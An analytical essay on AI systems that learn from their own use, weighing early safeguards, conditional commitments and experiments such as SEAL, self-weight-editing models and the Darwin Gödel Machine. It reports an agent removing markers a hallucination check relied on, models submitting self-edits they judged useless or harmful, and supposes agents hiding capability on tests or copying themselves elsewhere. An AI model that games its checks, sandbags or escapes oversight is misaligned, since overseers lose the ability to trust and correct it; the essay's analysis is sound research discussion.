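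Another reply to Patel, from a writer of the *AI 2027* scenario, gave even odds by the end of 2028. The writer reasoned that AI systems that code better than people would speed up AI research and bring forward discoveries that might otherwise come in 2032. Patel found this "super implausible", because the automated researchers would have to work out how to learn from experience without the basic learning abilities of a child. Newer evidence makes it somewhat less implausible. According to CityNews' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026), Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude was leading 26% of its model research and development, meaning it could complete most of a given task from a high-level prompt, under human supervision. A system can evidently do a good deal of AI research without learning as people do. That is still far from inventing a new way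 to learn. John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told the same reporters that experiments in getting AI to train and improve other AI systems had brought minor improvements and no big creative leaps.

The claim also has an important exception in Cursor Tab, a program that predicts a programmer's next edit and does change its weights through use. According to *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), it handles more than 400 million requests a day and learns from whether programmers accept its suggestions. Its developers release a new version and collect the data for the next one within about two hours. The updated program made 21% fewer suggestions, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Cursor Tab learns one narrow skill, so it doesn't contradict Patel's claim about learning a whole job, although a narrow skill was enough for the shop's agent to go wrong.

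Patel's video editor would be clear evidence that the claim no longer held. An earlier and more useful warning would be a system whose lasting updates made it better at several unrelated jobs without making it worse at those it could already do. Patel expects "lots of heads up" of this kind. In June, though, he wrote that once AI can learn on the job, its copies could do every job in the economy and combine what they learned, and might quite rapidly amount to a superintelligence. By December he thought the gains would be slower, because rivals would copy the method and the millionth AI consultant would learn little that the others had missed. He gives reasons to think the danger is some years off but none to think it will be small when it arrives.

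### Who decides what a system learns

A model's weights change only if an engineer collects data, sets up the training and puts the result into use. The companies behind the leading chatbots do not let a model retrain itself on each conversation as it happens, and Transformer gives a good reason: hostile users could easily make such a model racist, as Tay's users tried to do, and even well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. On this view, whether a system adapts is an engineering decision that people can make carefully.

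Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, make the broadest version of the argument in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They describe AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they argue that this requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, and the spread of those products through the economy. They expect the last stage to take decades because organizations, laws and habits change slowly. A laboratory might get a model to learn continually next year, but a hospital would still have to decide whether to use it in patient care.

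Lyft, the ride-hailing company, acted much as we would expect from this argument. In 2021 it introduced an algorithm that assigns drivers to passengers and keeps learning from the results. Behdin and colleagues recount that Lyft's engineers wrote that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult". Before using it everywhere, the engineers tested its safety and performance in extensive experiments that switched back and forth between the old method and the new one.

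Patel thinks slow adoption poorly explains why AI has not changed the economy more, and he calls that explanation "cope". Borrowing a comparison from Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants fit into an economy immediately, so a machine with the same abilities should too. It should be even easier to take on than a person, because it could read all of a company's messages in minutes and an employer could copy one that had already proved itself. If Patel is right, businesses have been slow because the models were not good enough, and much of the delay will disappear as the models improve.

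But his point about copies is much stronger for frozen models, since copies that learn from different jobs diverge. An AI that learned like an employee would need something like an employee's probation and supervision, and Narayanan and Kapoor expect institutions of this kind to slow things down.

A bigger weakness is that deciding to let a system learn is different from deciding what it learns. People write the update rule f, but users supply much of the record τ and the feedback r it applies to. No one could read the 400 million requests that reach Cursor Tab each day. People can also hand over parts of the rule itself. MIT News reports that the MIT model could select its own training data, learning speed and number of training rounds. Behdin and colleagues recommend going further and letting the system decide when and how it is retrained. They object to ordinary retraining partly because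 people make those decisions, which limits the system to what people know.

Competition encourages companies to give up such decisions. Lyft's algorithm brought in more than $30 million of extra revenue a year, which would make it expensive to turn off. Elon Musk said in March 2026 that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" in improving his company's Grok models, and that full automation would come by the end of 2027 at the latest, CityNews reports. Anthropic wants to be able to slow down, and has said it would do so if its global competitors verifiably did the same. Musk and Anthropic were talking about building new models, not about models that learn from their users, but in both cases a company can have a choice in principle and feel unable to act on it alone.

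The claim that people decide is a prediction about their behaviour, so their behaviour can refute it. There would be strong evidence against it if hospitals and banks started running systems that updated themselves without review, or if businesses that wanted to switch off learning kept it on because their rivals did. If operators regularly turned down profitable updates they could not check, people who fear these systems would have good reason to relax.

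### Whether learning makes a system safer

Freezing a system has dangers too. Behdin and colleagues at the Alberta Machine Intelligence Institute criticize the usual practice of training a system, freezing it and retraining it only when it has become noticeably worse. They list four ways conditions can change after training. A system's own actions change its surroundings, as when Lyft's algorithm sends a driver across town. Surroundings also change for other reasons, such as wear in a robot's joints. People change what they want, such as by introducing new safety rules, and situations arise that no training covered. In a small simulation of a pendulum with a rusting joint, a frozen controller failed as friction built up, while one that kept learning maintained its performance.

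They recommend continual learning where the world is too complicated for a system to work out the best way of acting in advance, and where the system still receives a trustworthy measure of how well it is doing. Their example of a system that doesn't need to keep learning is a modern checkers program, which has provably solved the game and could not improve its results.

They describe learning with a function:

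σ: H → Δ(Π)

Here H is the set of possible histories, each a complete record of what the system has done and observed. Π is the set of policies, or ways of choosing actions, that the system can represent, and Δ(Π) is the set of ways to spread probability over those policies. The learning rule σ takes the system's history and returns the policies it may adopt next. A continual learner never settles permanently on one policy. By the paper's definition, a problem calls for continual learning if the best agents for it never stop learning.

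"Best" in this definition means best at whatever the designers chose to measure. The argument therefore gives good reason to expect that a system that keeps learning will perform better. It gives reason to expect that the system will be safer only if the measure includes safety. Cursor measured accepted suggestions, and for Lyft, Behdin and colleagues report revenue, pickup times and the use of drivers' time. By the same method, the shop's agent would count as a success because its ratings went up.

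Behdin and colleagues answer the safety objection by arguing that a fixed system either gets worse in unsafe ways or needs people to intervene, and that both carry risks. They advise operators to monitor a learning system constantly and keep a fallback policy ready. This is sensible advice, and they are right that a fixed system can become unsafe, because a robot arm that slowly loses its accuracy could injure someone. But an engineer can retrain the arm every month and test it before it goes back to work. To show that the arm should instead decide for itself when to learn, they would have to compare it with an arm retrained on that schedule. The pendulum experiment compared a learner with a controller that nobody retrained.

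Patel made a related argument to Sutskever that aircraft crash far less often than they did decades ago, and bugs in the Linux operating system are harder to find, mostly because people used these things, noticed failures and corrected them. Sutskever said that he too had come to put more weight on releasing AI gradually. But engineers made those corrections, whereas an AI system that learns from its own interactions changes itself while in use. The history of aviation supports releasing systems early and fixing them often, which a company can also do by releasing a series of frozen models.

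Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has described more precisely when people can rely on continued training to correct errors. In *Low-stakes alignment* (2021), he calls a situation low-stakes if no small number of decisions matters much, so that people care only about a system's average behavior over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain it. If a system in such a situation mishandles something unfamiliar, training on the mistake makes it rare before much harm builds up.

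Simple arithmetic shows why this works. If a system makes M mistakes before training corrects it, each mistake costs c, and the system makes N decisions in all, the average cost per decision is

M × c / N

Suppose the shop's agent gives 500 unnecessary refunds of £20 before its owners retrain it. The refunds cost £10,000, but that is only a penny per chat over a million chats, and the loss matters less the longer the agent runs.

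The result depends on M staying small. If Behdin and colleagues are right that new situations never stop arising, M will keep growing with N, and the average loss will level off instead of shrinking towards zero. The feedback also has to reflect the mistakes, and the shop's star ratings did not. Christiano treats finding the right feedback as a separate problem that low stakes do not solve.

Above all, c has to be small. If an agent in charge of a hospital's drug supply makes a fatal error, retraining it afterwards doesn't help the patient. Retraining also doesn't undo a leak of records or delete the copy that Byrnes's agent makes of itself on another computer. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge a version of this problem. They use histories in their mathematics because a real system can never return to an earlier situation, and they warn that a system may wrongly treat rare disasters as impossible.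 They also note that many real systems can fail irreversibly, which makes average reward a misleading way to judge them.

The case for learning is therefore strongest for systems like Lyft's, where a bad decision usually means a longer wait for a car. Anyone who wants to extend it to hospitals should reconsider if a closely monitored learning system caused serious harm that a system frozen between scheduled retrainings would have avoided. Critics should also reconsider if trials comparing the two measured harmful failures instead of reward and found fewer in the learning system.

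## The case for establishing control before capability grows

The weakness of today's self-adapting systems can also be a reason to act now. Engineers can easily study, correct and switch off a weak system, but they may not be able to do this with a stronger one. This argument rests on doubt that there will be enough time to prepare once the danger is obvious, and it does not require predicting when stronger systems will arrive.

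Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, argues in his book *Human Compatible* (2019) for establishing control of AI before it becomes more capable. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong*, an article based on the book, he writes that the right time to worry about a problem depends partly on how long the solution will take. If an asteroid were on course to hit the Earth in 2069, nobody would suggest waiting until 2068 to start work, because nobody could know in advance how long it would take to stop it. In a lighter version from the book, retold in Time's *Stuart Russell*, aliens email humanity that they will arrive in 30 to 50 years and receive an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office.

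Astronomers would know when the asteroid was coming and what would count as stopping it. Nobody knows either of these things about advanced AI, so the asteroid comparison supports starting research now better than it supports any particular rule. Russell was also thinking of machines far more capable than the online shop's agent. He believes such machines would foresee an attempt to switch them off and prevent it. But his point about preparation applies to less capable systems too. A hospital can restore last month's version of its drug-ordering agent only if it started saving versions before anything went wrong.

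### The order in which technologies arrive

The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier proposed a general strategy of this kind in *Existential Risks* (2002). He argued that people probably can't prevent a technology with large commercial potential, since a ban would be very hard to enforce everywhere, but they may still be able to influence how fast different technologies develop and which comes first. His strategy, which he called "differential technological development", is to slow down dangerous technologies and speed up those that protect people from them, so that, for example, vaccines and sensors arrive before new biological weapons.

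For self-adapting AI, the same strategy would mean developing ways to inspect memories, test updates and restore old versions before letting agents learn unsupervised in important jobs. Bostrom's main reason for acting early was that nobody gets to learn from a disaster that destroys humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Trial and error is enough for handling a shop's refunds, but it can't work for disasters of that kind.

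Bostrom's argument is compatible with fast progress, as long as the protection comes first. In the same paper he wrote that it would be desirable to get superintelligence early, because it could help with other dangers, such as those from nanotechnology.

### Collingridge's dilemma

To act early, people have to know which harms to prevent. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, thought this was usually impossible. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but don't know enough about its harms to justify doing so. By the time they do know, control "has become costly and slow".

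Collingridge's example was the car, as Croy (1996) recounts in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people designed and used cars, but nobody could have foreseen the problems of air pollution and leaded petrol. Today everyone knows about these problems, but so many other things depend on cars that much else would have to change too. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that groups with an interest in keeping a technology grow up around it and obstruct efforts to control it.

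The shop could easily get into the same position. In the first month, its manager could turn off the agent's learning in an afternoon but would have no particular reason to. Two years later, the manager can see the refund habit in the accounts, but by then the shop has dismissed its service staff, its suppliers have connected their software to the agent, and its customers have come to expect refunds.

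Collingridge recommended making decisions that are easy to correct, since he did not think better forecasting would solve this problem. If such a decision turns out to be a mistake, people can discover it quickly and cheaply, it does little damage, and they can undo the damage at little expense. He called these decisions corrigible, the word AI researchers now apply to AI systems. Genus and Stirling list other parts of his advice in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, such as keeping several options open, avoiding large fixed costs, and preferring many small units to a few very large ones. He also advised against decisions that people cannot take in small steps.

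A group of hospitals could follow this advice by letting the drug-ordering agent learn in one pharmacy while the agents in the others stay unchanged. Pharmacists would keep placing some orders by hand so they didn't forget how. If the learning went badly, the group would have only one pharmacy to fix and people who could run it in the meantime.

Croy objects that flexibility costs money, as Collingridge admitted. A developer can't spend everything on detecting and correcting errors, and to decide how much to spend, she needs some idea of how frequent and serious the errors will be. If she can't predict anything, she has no reason to prefer the flexible design. Croy's solution is that prediction comes in degrees. In 1990, people could foresee the effects of an electric car much better than anyone could have foreseen the effects of the first cars, because they had decades of experience with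 cars.

Operators now know roughly what to guard against in a self-adapting agent with modest abilities, because of Wiener's warnings, Tay and the failures that Shao and colleagues found. People know far less about a system that could make long plans and hide them, so Croy's objection is still serious for such a system.

### How much early control is worth

A simple formula helps with Croy's question of how much to spend. The hospital and all the numbers in this illustration are invented.

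Suppose that a hospital is considering safeguards for its drug-ordering agent, and that they cost c. If it waits, there is a probability q that the warning will come too late to prevent a loss, L. If the warning comes in time, assume that the hospital can fix the problem for nothing. The safeguards would prevent a share e of the loss. The expected cost of waiting is then q × L, and the expected cost of acting early is c + q × (1 − e) × L. Acting early is cheaper when

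c < q × e × L

Suppose the safeguards cost £200,000, the probability of a late warning is 10%, and the loss would be £50 million. If the safeguards would prevent 40% of the loss, the right-hand side is £2 million, ten times their cost, and the hospital should buy them. But if the agent fails in a way the safeguards' designers never considered, so that the safeguards prevent only 1% of the loss, the right-hand side falls to £50,000 and the hospital would do better not to buy them. The hospital breaks even when e is 4%.

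A safeguard that prevents only a small share, e, of a loss, L, can still be worth buying if L is large. If L were £5 billion, safeguards that prevent 1% of it would be worth £50 million. People who fear human extinction can make L as large as they like, and almost any safeguard will then seem worth buying. But the same reasoning would justify a useless safeguard just as strongly if somebody guessed that it had a 1% effect. If e is actually zero, no loss is large enough to justify the cost, and if the safeguard makes staff careless, e is negative. Evidence that a safeguard works should therefore count for more than a frightening description of what might happen without it.

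The assumption that a timely warning makes the problem free to fix overstates the case for waiting, since Collingridge argued that late control is expensive. But a hospital that waits may be able to buy better safeguards for less. The value of q is lower for a system that keeps readable notes than for one whose weights change.

### Controls for systems nobody has built

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, has in effect argued that e is close to zero. When he was Meta's chief AI scientist, he compared worrying about advanced AI to asking someone in 1930 how to make a turbojet safe. Nobody could have answered, because nobody had invented the turbojet. According to Geo News' *What makes Meta scientist Yann LeCun so sure AI is absolutely safe?*, he concluded that engineers eventually made jets extremely reliable and would do the same with AI.

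LeCun is right that some safety work has to wait. Nobody in 1930 could have worked out how to stop a turbine blade from cracking, and a method for detecting deception in today's models may not work on very different ones. But engineers in 1930 could already test aircraft before carrying passengers and investigate crashes, and both practices were still useful when jets arrived. Similarly, saving old versions of an agent, recording what changed and keeping staff who can do its job should help with almost any system that people can still stop. So e may be quite high for these measures and close to zero for others.

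The jet is also a poor comparison for systems that already exist. Cursor Tab already learns from its users, so engineers can study that kind of learning now. LeCun himself says in Time's *Yann LeCun* that it would have been stupid to build the first transatlantic jet and fill it with a thousand people without testing it. But a self-adapting system may change after testing, while an airliner's engine keeps the design that was tested.

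Andrew Ng objects that the problem is too far away. In 2015, when he was chief scientist at Baidu, he said he did not work on preventing evil AI for the same reason he did not worry about overpopulation on Mars. Montgomery (2023), in *Ng Discovers that Mars is Suddenly Overpopulated*, quotes the remark to show how badly it had aged. Ng also stressed that intelligence is not sentience and saw no realistic path to sentient, evil machines. That is a fair answer to films about killer robots, but it does not address the refund habit, which required neither sentience nor malice.

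Russell replies that nobody is trying to move billions of people to Mars, whereas companies are putting huge resources into making AI more capable. He thinks a better comparison is a plan to move humanity to Mars without considering what people would breathe there. This answers the analogy, but Ng could still say that work on a distant problem takes people away from present ones. That objection is weakest against early controls that are already useful. For example, a shop that can restore an old version of its agent is protected if the agent starts mishandling refunds next week, as well as against anything worse.

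### Delay and rivals

Safeguards can also do harm if they delay something valuable. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. About 170,000 people die every day, and he thinks superintelligence could cure disease and ageing.

His simplest model assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence lowered everyone's risk of death to that of a healthy 20-year-old, they would have about 1,400. Let x be the probability that launching it kills everyone. Launching it now, rather than never, raises life expectancy if

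(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

This is true for any x below about 97%. The result is startling mainly because 1,400 is so much larger than 40 and the model counts only people who already exist. When Bostrom lets the risk fall over time, some delay is often best in his models, commonly months or a few years. Launching early is usually better if safety research is progressing very slowly, since people would die during the wait and the risk would barely fall. For the same reason, the hospital shouldn't buy safeguards with an e near zero. But if the risk is extremely high and isn't falling, the best choice in the model is never to launch.

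In *Full speed ahead*, Haggstrom calls the acceleration he sees Bostrom defending "abhorrent" in present circumstances. A reader commenting on the LessWrong forum's copy of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* objected more specifically that the patient in its surgery comparison has no say in whether to operate. Both objections matter because superintelligence would affect people who never agreed to the risk.

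Controlling a modest learning system rarely involves a delay of this kind. If the shop checks each update before using it, customers may wait a day for a slightly better agent. Delay can do more harm in a hospital, where patients may suffer from dangerous mistakes that an update would have prevented. The hospital should count that harm as part of c. Russell adds that failing to control a technology can destroy its benefits. He notes that after Chernobyl, the world added nuclear capacity between 1991 and 2010 at about a tenth of the earlier rate. The accident was probably not the only cause, since reactors were also expensive to build, but it shows that rushing a technology can delay its later use.

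Rivals are a harder problem. Bostrom asked in 2002 what a ban would achieve if most countries enforced it but a less scrupulous one went ahead. Genus and Stirling report that Collingridge thought competition between companies made mistakes harder to correct, because competitors focus on improving the technology they already have and stop considering alternatives.

Some early controls are worth having even if rivals don't adopt them. The shop pays for its own agent's unnecessary refunds, so it gains from a rollback even if no other shop has one. The objection is much stronger when a company pays for a safeguard that mostly benefits other people, such as measures against a system that might escape human control altogether. Each company then has a reason to wait for the others to act, and careful companies may lose business to careless ones.

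The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, wants governments to delay superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, requiring more transparency from AI companies, and spreading power among more companies and countries, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). On the 80,000 Hours Podcast, Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the group's researchers, discussed how the United States and China might agree to this. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) summarise the aim as "keeping the whole thing reversible", which is close to Collingridge's advice. Even with the slowdown, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s. Such an agreement would answer the objection about rivals, but it would be very hard to reach, and a hospital deciding whether to let its agent learn can't wait for it.

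### Conditional commitments

A company that does not want to pay for every safeguard now, or to trust that it will act in time later, can make a conditional commitment that if a system reaches a certain measured capability, a specified safeguard must be in place before the system goes any further. A hospital might promise that if its agent learns to place orders that pass the pharmacy's automatic checks but that a pharmacist would reject, no update will take effect without a pharmacist's approval. The hospital postpones most of c until it has evidence that the safeguard is needed. Regular measurement also lowers q, because people are looking for the warning.

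Bostrom's 2026 paper gives two reasons for this approach. He expects safety research to speed up sharply once researchers have the actual system to study, so a pause at that point should achieve more than an equally long pause earlier. He sums this up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He also finds that when tests can reveal how risky a system is, the best policy responds to the results and outperforms any fixed launch date.

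But the tests have to be good enough. In his model, a system with a probability r of causing catastrophe fails each test with probability r. A system with a 10% risk passes nine times in ten, and one with a 20% risk passes eight times in ten, so a single pass hardly distinguishes them, though the second is twice as dangerous. Such tests are useful for catching terrible systems but poor at showing that a system is safe.

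The threshold for adding a safeguard must also leave enough time to install it. Suppose an agent becomes dangerous when it scores 80 out of 100 on some test, and learning raises its score by at most 3 points a week. The company tests it every four weeks and needs six more weeks to install the safeguard. In the worst case, the agent crosses the threshold just after a test and gains 30 points in the ten weeks before the safeguard is ready, so the threshold can be no higher than 50. If the company can freeze the agent as soon as it fails a test, the agent can gain only 12 points after crossing the threshold, which can then rise to 68. Being able to switch off learning quickly therefore lets a company use a more capable agent safely. The calculation assumes that learning is gradual and that the score reflects what the agent can do. The second assumption would be false if the agent could recognise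 the test and hold back.

A conditional commitment also doesn't remove the need for early work. A company that reaches its threshold without a working safeguard must either stop or break its promise, and the pressure to break it will be greatest when the new system is most valuable. Someone has to develop safeguards beforehand, including some that may turn out to be unnecessary.

Bostrom says that safety testing is valuable only if decision-makers are willing and able to act on the results. The person who reads the results should therefore have the authority to stop the system, and ideally should not lose a bonus for doing so. If stopping would let a competitor take the market, the company also needs some assurance that its competitors have promised to act on their own test results, and a way to check that they do.

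## How well current systems learn from their own interactions

A company that promises to add safeguards when its agent reaches a certain score needs some idea of how fast learning can raise that score. If the agent learns only by storing notes, the speed depends largely on what the notes contain. Systems that change their own weights or code could in principle acquire new abilities, and researchers have tested several on problems they had not seen. The gains are real but narrower than one would expect from the headline figures, and the experiments don't show that they accumulate over months of use.

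### A model that writes its own training material

The Mint columnist's evidence for rapid learning came from SEAL, the MIT system that Zweiger, Pari and colleagues describe in *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025). They compare it to a student who rewrites lecture notes before an exam instead of rereading the textbook. Given a passage of text, SEAL works as follows:

1. The model reads the passage and writes a list of statements that follow from it.
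2. A standard training algorithm adjusts the model's weights to make those statements more probable. Engineers call this kind of extra training on a small set of examples fine-tuning.
3. The adjusted model answers questions about the passage without seeing it.
4. After trying several lists, the researchers train the model to write more lists like the ones that helped.

In symbols, with θ for the weights, each trial is

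θ′ = train(θ, notes)

r = 1 if θ′ scores higher than θ, and 0 otherwise

The model then practises writing only the notes that scored 1 or, in the experiment with passages, only the best of five lists. People designed the overall procedure, but the model writes the material it learns from and gets better at writing it.

The researchers tried this on a model with 7 billion weights, using 200 passages and 974 questions from a standard reading test. The table gives the share of questions the model answered correctly without being shown the passage.

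| What the model trained on | One passage at a time | All 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage alone | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes, before practice | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after practice (SEAL) | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage alone hardly helped, so the notes matter. When the model learned one passage at a time, SEAL's notes beat those of GPT-4.1, a much larger OpenAI model, by only 0.7 points, or about seven questions. When it learned all 200 passages together, which is closer to real use, SEAL's notes beat GPT-4.1's by 4.4 points, but they beat the notes its own model wrote before any practice by only 2.8 points.

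A simpler system that saved the passages as text and looked up the right one would probably score well above 43.8% on this test, because the researchers chose passages that the model could understand fully when it had them in front of it. Learning through the weights is more useful when there is too much material to look up, or when the lesson is a skill that a model can't pick up by reading.

The more famous result came from a second experiment, with a model of only 1 billion weights. It had to solve puzzles from the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, in which a few pairs of grids illustrate a rule and the solver applies the rule to a new grid. The model's "notes" were settings for its own training rather than text about the puzzle. They included whether to create extra examples by flipping or resizing the grids, how fast to learn, and how many times to go through the examples. The model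 practised choosing settings on 11 puzzles. The researchers then tested it on eight others, with five attempts at each, for 40 in all.

Without any training on the examples, the model solved none of the puzzles. When it chose training settings without having practised, eight of its 40 attempts (20%) succeeded. After practice, 29 of 40 (72.5%) did. A training recipe designed by people scored 100% because the researchers had kept only puzzles that the recipe could solve. Most of the puzzles they excluded were too hard for such a small model.

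SEAL therefore learned to choose training settings almost as well as people had. Because people had used the same settings for every puzzle, SEAL may have needed to find only one good combination. Nothing it learned from one test puzzle carried over to the next, because each attempt started from a fresh copy of the model.

One practical obstacle to using SEAL in a product is computing time. Evaluating each set of notes means fine-tuning and testing a whole model, which takes 30 to 45 seconds. One round of practice on 50 passages needed 750 such trials and took about six hours on two high-end AI chips. Cursor Tab handles 400 million requests a day, and running one 30-second trial for each would require about 139,000 such pairs of chips working around the clock.

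The other obstacle is feedback. Every passage came with questions and correct answers, so the researchers could tell which notes had helped. A customer's chat with the online shop has no such answers, and the star rating is a poor substitute. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write its own test questions while it still has the passage. This might work for facts, but if the model misunderstood the passage, its questions could contain the same mistake.

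### A model that edits its own weights

SEAL leaves the weight changes to a training algorithm, which calculates them from the model's errors. Fan, He and colleagues removed that algorithm in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (preprint, November 2026). They let a model with 27 billion weights write code to choose which weights to change and by how much.

Each session began with graded answers to 256 practice math problems. The model could then inspect and change its weights and look at the intermediate numbers its network computes. It could run itself up to 20 times, usually to compare the edited and unedited versions on the same problems. In the most successful series of sessions, the researchers' software also tested the final edit on problems it had withheld. The model saw the result and either submitted the edit or withdrew it.

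The model's main weakness was that it often failed to finish its answers. Each answer had a limit of 16,384 tokens, or word fragments, and an unfinished answer counted as wrong. About a third of its answers hit the limit, including one in which it repeated the same sentence 549 times.

The model withdrew from five of the first eight sessions without submitting an edit. In three of these it found no edit worth keeping, and in the other two an extra check showed a gain of only 0.2 points. It submitted an edit in each of the remaining three sessions, and the researchers tested these on 490 unseen problems, with eight answers per problem. The original model got 57.2% right, and the edited versions got 57.8%, 61.3% and 63.8%. The smallest gain could easily be chance, but the other two are much too large for that. Two sessions under an earlier version of the setup had produced no edit.

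The best edit simply raised one type of setting by the same amount in 48 of the network's layers. The share of unfinished answers then fell from 33.6% to 26.1%. This 7.5-point fall was slightly larger than the 6.6-point rise in accuracy, so the model probably improved mainly by finishing more answers, not by getting better at mathematics. The improvement was real and it lasted, but a user might have achieved something similar by allowing longer answers.

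Fan and colleagues emphasize that the accuracy of "the model in use" rose over the eight sessions and never fell. But every session started from the original weights, so the rise doesn't show a model building on what it learned before. The three submitted edits were separate attempts, and each replaced the last. They happened to come in order from worst to best, which has a one in six chance of happening if the order is random. If the sessions had run in reverse, the same replacement rule would have lowered accuracy from 63.8% to 61.3% and then to 57.8%.

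The check before submission also gave only a rough estimate of the final gain. It showed a 2.5-point gain both for the edit that gained 0.5 points on the final test and for the one that gained 6.6. The check used fewer problems and a much shorter answer limit than the final test, which may explain the difference. A check like this can identify edits that are useless or seriously harmful, but it can't reliably pick the better of two decent ones.

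The smaller models in the same family show why a check is necessary. They worked under the earlier rules, which had no reserved problems.

- The model with 2 billion weights made no edit, and about nine in ten of its attempts to run code failed.
- The model with 4 billion weights ran 17 comparisons, in every one of which the edited version solved nothing. It kept adding edits anyway and withdrew them only at the end.
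- The model with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that took its accuracy on 200 unseen problems from 47.5% to zero. It had tested the edit only on problems it already got wrong, so the tests could not reveal that it was losing abilities.

A test on held-out problems would have exposed the 9-billion-parameter model's mistake. But under these rules the model would still have decided whether to submit its changes, and it had submitted them even after concluding that they either did nothing or made things worse.

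In another experiment, the researchers overwrote eight rows of numbers in a copy of the 27-billion-weight model, which left the copy unable to solve anything. The undamaged model then had to find and fix the damage. It correctly identified the damaged part, but it also altered 19 undamaged parts. With all these changes, the copy scored 33.0% on 200 problems, compared with 58.5% for the original. When the researchers applied only the change to the damaged part, the copy scored 55.0%, so the unnecessary changes had undone much of the repair's benefit.

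These are impressive abilities for a model of moderate size, and Fan and colleagues argue that they emerge with scale. The evidence is still thin, because it comes from one family of models and each smaller model had only one complete session on its own weights. The tests of the models' edits to themselves covered only mathematics, so we don't know whether an edit damaged other abilities or weakened refusals. The researchers want people to evaluate every version a model makes of itself for safety as well as performance, and want each one "confirmed by a person before it is used".

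### An agent that rewrites its own code

Changing an agent's code is easier than changing its weights, and the gains so far have been larger. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* traces the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. He imagined a machine that rewrites any part of its own code, including the part that learns, whenever it can prove mathematically that the change is an improvement. In practice nobody can prove this for most changes, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) used a test instead of a proof in *Darwin Gödel Machine*.

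The system starts with one simple programming agent and keeps an archive of its descendants. In each round it picks an agent from the archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent reads the logs of its past attempts, proposes one improvement and writes it into its own code. The system then tests the new agent on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it can still edit code. Keeping weaker agents helped, because the best agent descended from versions that had scored worse than their parents.

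After 80 rounds, the agent solved 50% of tasks on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, up from 20%. On Polyglot, a test in several programming languages, it went from 14.2% to 30.7%. The language model inside the agent, Claude 3.5 Sonnet in the SWE-bench runs, did not change. The agent improved its tools and workflow, for example by viewing a few lines of a file instead of all of it, and by making several attempts at a task and having a model choose the best.

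The Polyglot results also show the risk of judging a self-improving system by the test it has been improving on. The system used 50 tasks to choose among its agents, and the score on those tasks rose from 14% to 38%. The same agent scored only 30.7% on the full set. The gain shrank from 24 points to 16.5, presumably because an agent that does unusually well on 50 tasks is partly lucky.

Still, most of the improvement was real. An agent that had developed on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, where it had never practised, about twice the original agent's score. With the newer Claude 3.7 Sonnet as its language model, the improved agent solved 59.5% of the SWE-bench tasks tested, compared with 19% for the original agent with the same model. A company could therefore keep the improved code when it switches to a better model.

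In a second version of the experiment, the original agent made all the changes, so improvements to its descendants did not make it better at revising them. Progress levelled off quickly, whereas it continued in the full system. This suggests that agents that were better at programming were also better at improving themselves, which is a modest form of the feedback that people fear in recursive self-improvement.

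However, the system couldn't change its rules for choosing agents or improve its underlying model, and one run on SWE-bench took about two weeks. Its feedback came from automatic tests of programming tasks, and few other jobs have such tests.

Some of these limits are already weakening. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-agent, which changes its own tools while working on a task. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), some later systems, including Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure they use to modify themselves, and have improved in several fields. People no longer fully control f, the update rule introduced at the start, in such systems.

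*Darwin Godel Machine*, a set of online course notes, gives a second-hand account of the Darwin Gödel Machine raising its score by removing markers that a check used to detect made-up output. Zhang and colleagues ran a preliminary experiment on reducing made-up output, but they say they found no evidence of harmful or malicious behaviour in the agents. These accounts could both be true, because an agent can disable a check that lowers its score without any malice. This would be the same kind of failure as the shop's refund habit, except that the agent would have changed how it was measured as well as how it behaved.

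### What released products learn

Products that millions of people use learn in much simpler ways. ChatGPT and Claude, like the shop's agent, can keep notes on earlier chats and use them in later ones without changing the model's weights.

Keeping notes on past interactions makes an assistant more useful without necessarily making it more capable. If a user once mentioned a nut allergy, the assistant can leave nuts out of every later recipe, but it has not become better at writing recipes. Notes can also contain methods. A programming agent might record that a project's tests fail unless the database is running, and then work faster on that project. Such notes can add up to a lot of local knowledge, but they help only if the agent retrieves the right one at the right time and the model can already do what it describes. Patel's comparison with teaching the saxophone by letter applies to skills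 the model doesn't already have.

Cursor Tab, which predicts a programmer's next edit, goes further because its weights change through use. It avoids both of SEAL's obstacles. Programmers accept or ignore each suggestion as part of their normal work, so feedback is plentiful and takes almost no extra effort to collect. The company trains on a large batch of this feedback instead of running a separate experiment for each request.

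Even so, the published gain is smaller than it looks. If the number of opportunities stayed the same, 21% fewer suggestions with a 28% higher acceptance rate changed the number of accepted ones by a factor of

0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01

So programmers accepted about as many suggestions as before. The program had largely learned when not to make suggestions. This is valuable to someone trying to concentrate, but it is not evidence that the program had become much better at writing code.

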